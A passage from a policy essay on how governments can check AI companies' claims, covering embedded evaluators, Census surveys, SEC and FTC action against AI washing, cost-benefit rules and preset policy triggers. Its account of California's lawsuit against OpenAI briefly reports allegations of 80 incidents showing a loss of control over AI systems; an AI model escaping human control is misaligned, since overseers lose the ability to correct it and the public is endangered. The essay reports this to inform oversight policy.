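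METR's findings under the Anthropic arrangement contradicted the impression given by the company's own August report, which is the best sign so far that an embedded evaluator can be independent. The arrangement's main failing is that readers can't check most of the evidence, though METR could at least list the important items it wasn't able to discuss.

OpenAI's four assessors had published nothing from their pilots by early December. If the pilots go well, they will report on whether models behave as they should and whether safeguards work, but none of them is responsible for checking OpenAI's claims about how capable its models are or what they do for customers. An official who wanted to verify talk of an "AGI era" would need a fifth assessor with a broad sample of real jobs.

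### Surveys and action against false claims

Statistical agencies can measure AI use and its economic effects without a company's permission. The Census Bureau's surveys showed that most firms use AI only lightly, but they missed AI use that employees don't tell their employers about. The bureau has also changed the wording of its questions twice, so results from before and after each change aren't directly comparable.

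The bureau could prevent that damage by asking, for one round, a random half of businesses the old question and the other half the new one. If 10,000 businesses answered each version and about a quarter said yes, the difference between the two results would measure the effect of the wording to within about 1.2 percentage points. A few questions about hours of use and whether the business has reorganised its work would be more informative than another count of users.

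Regulators can also punish false claims about AI. In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a total of $400,000 for misdescribing their use of AI. A year later it accused the founder of Nate, a shopping app, of raising more than $42 million by telling investors that AI completed customers' purchases, when contract workers were completing them by hand.

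The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, pursued DoNotPay for advertising a "robot lawyer" without testing whether its work matched a lawyer's. It also acted against Workado, which claimed that its tool for detecting AI-written text was 98 percent accurate. The FTC said independent testing found the tool 53 percent accurate on general text, slightly better than guessing.

These cases exposed AI washing that investors and customers could not easily have discovered. But each depended on a specific fact, such as who completed the purchases or how often the detector was right. American courts generally treat vague boasts as "puffery" that no sensible buyer would rely on, so "Welcome to the AGI era" is probably safe from both agencies. This rewards vagueness and makes the grandest claims the hardest to punish. Enforcement also usually comes after investors or customers have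 paid.

California has now brought a broader case. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack, under a law against "unfair" or "fraudulent" business practices. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta alleges OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive and wants a court to make it give up profits from risky practices. OpenAI answers that every major laboratory faces the same problem and that it has published detailed technical and independent reports on the incident. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* says that Bonta counts 80 incidents showing a loss of control. These are allegations, but a lawsuit can force a company to hand over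 documents that embedded evaluators have no power to demand.

### Deciding before the answer is known

Officials can act too early as well as too late. A country that had followed Hinton's 2016 advice to stop training radiologists would now be short of them and need more than a decade to train replacements. RAND's report lists other harms of acting too early, including rules that only large companies can afford to follow and research that nobody starts. These harms are easy to overlook because nobody can count the inventions that didn't happen.

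Acting too late could leave dangerous models in use without safeguards, or large numbers of people out of work with no programme ready to help them. A rough rule is to adopt a measure if

p × L > C

where p is the chance that the claim is true, L is the loss the measure would prevent if it is true, and C is what the measure costs. Suppose a measure costs $1 billion and would prevent a loss of $10 billion. It is worth adopting if the claim has more than a 10 percent chance of being true, so the analyst in the earlier example could recommend it at 20, 27 or 71 percent. If it costs $5 billion, the break-even point is 50 percent, and only the admission against interest would justify it. Officials can save themselves a lot of argument by working out the break-even point before they debate the probability.

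The rule is easy to abuse because someone can always imagine a larger loss. If the loss is $10 trillion, even a 0.1 percent chance of it would justify spending $10 billion. RAND makes a similar criticism of the argument that underpreparing is always worse. Officials can guard against this by asking how much of the loss a measure would prevent, which is often very little, and whether the government could reverse the measure if the claim proved false. For example, a government can reassign a team of evaluators within months, but it can't quickly rebuild a profession.

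Some measures make sense however likely a sudden change is. RAND recommends technical expertise within government, the capacity to test AI systems, better tracking of trends and forums for international coordination. Narayanan and Kapoor's resilience measures, such as incident reporting, also make sense. So do better surveys, because they would be as useful for showing that AI is spreading slowly as for detecting a sudden change.

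### Triggers set in advance

For more expensive measures, officials can decide now what they would do if an indicator reached a certain level. This prevents them from explaining away an inconvenient result and spares them from reacting to every product launch. In American unemployment insurance, for example, extra weeks of benefits start automatically when a state's unemployment rate passes a level set in law.

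Officials should choose an indicator that suits the policy they are considering. RAND's report argues that security measures should be based on what a model can demonstrably do, because a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists. Governments can base help for workers on observed changes in employment, pay and productivity. They shouldn't wait for either kind of evidence before supporting research, since laboratories and training programmes take years to build and lose much of their value if governments keep stopping and restarting them.

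RAND is wary of fully automatic "trip wires". AI systems have passed professional exams and reached top scores on benchmarks that their designers expected to last for years, and no single milestone caused a dramatic change in policy. Thresholds are hard to choose in advance, and people dispute what they mean once a system crosses them. A reasonable compromise is a trigger that requires officials to make a decision but doesn't dictate the policy. For example, a law could require a named minister to adopt a prepared measure within 60 days or publish the reasons for refusing. Someone other than the company being assessed must measure the indicator, or the trigger will have the same weakness as OpenAI's power to decide when to declare AGI.

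A trigger may come too late. Suppose AI agents' share of work hours doubles every six months, and a government wants a support programme running by the time the share reaches 8 percent. If the programme takes two years to create, the share will double four times in the meantime, so the trigger has to be 0.5 percent. Few surveys could reliably distinguish that from zero, and by the time officials were sure the share had reached it, they could no longer have the programme ready in time.

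But most of those two years would go on legislation, budgets and computer systems, all of which the government can prepare before the trigger is reached. If it then needs only six months to start payments, it can set the trigger at 4 percent, which a good survey could detect. Preparation costs money even if the programme never starts, though far less than running it.

This answer works less well for dangerous capabilities, where a single failure could do the damage. For those, officials need tests before release and have to accept some false alarms. They could also act on forecasts, as Anthropic's threshold allows, but they would then depend more on the company that makes the forecast. Preparation also has limits if AI takes over many kinds of office work at once. RAND points out that retraining might then fail because comparable new jobs may not appear in time. A government preparing for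 that possibility should be able to support people's incomes as well as retrain them.
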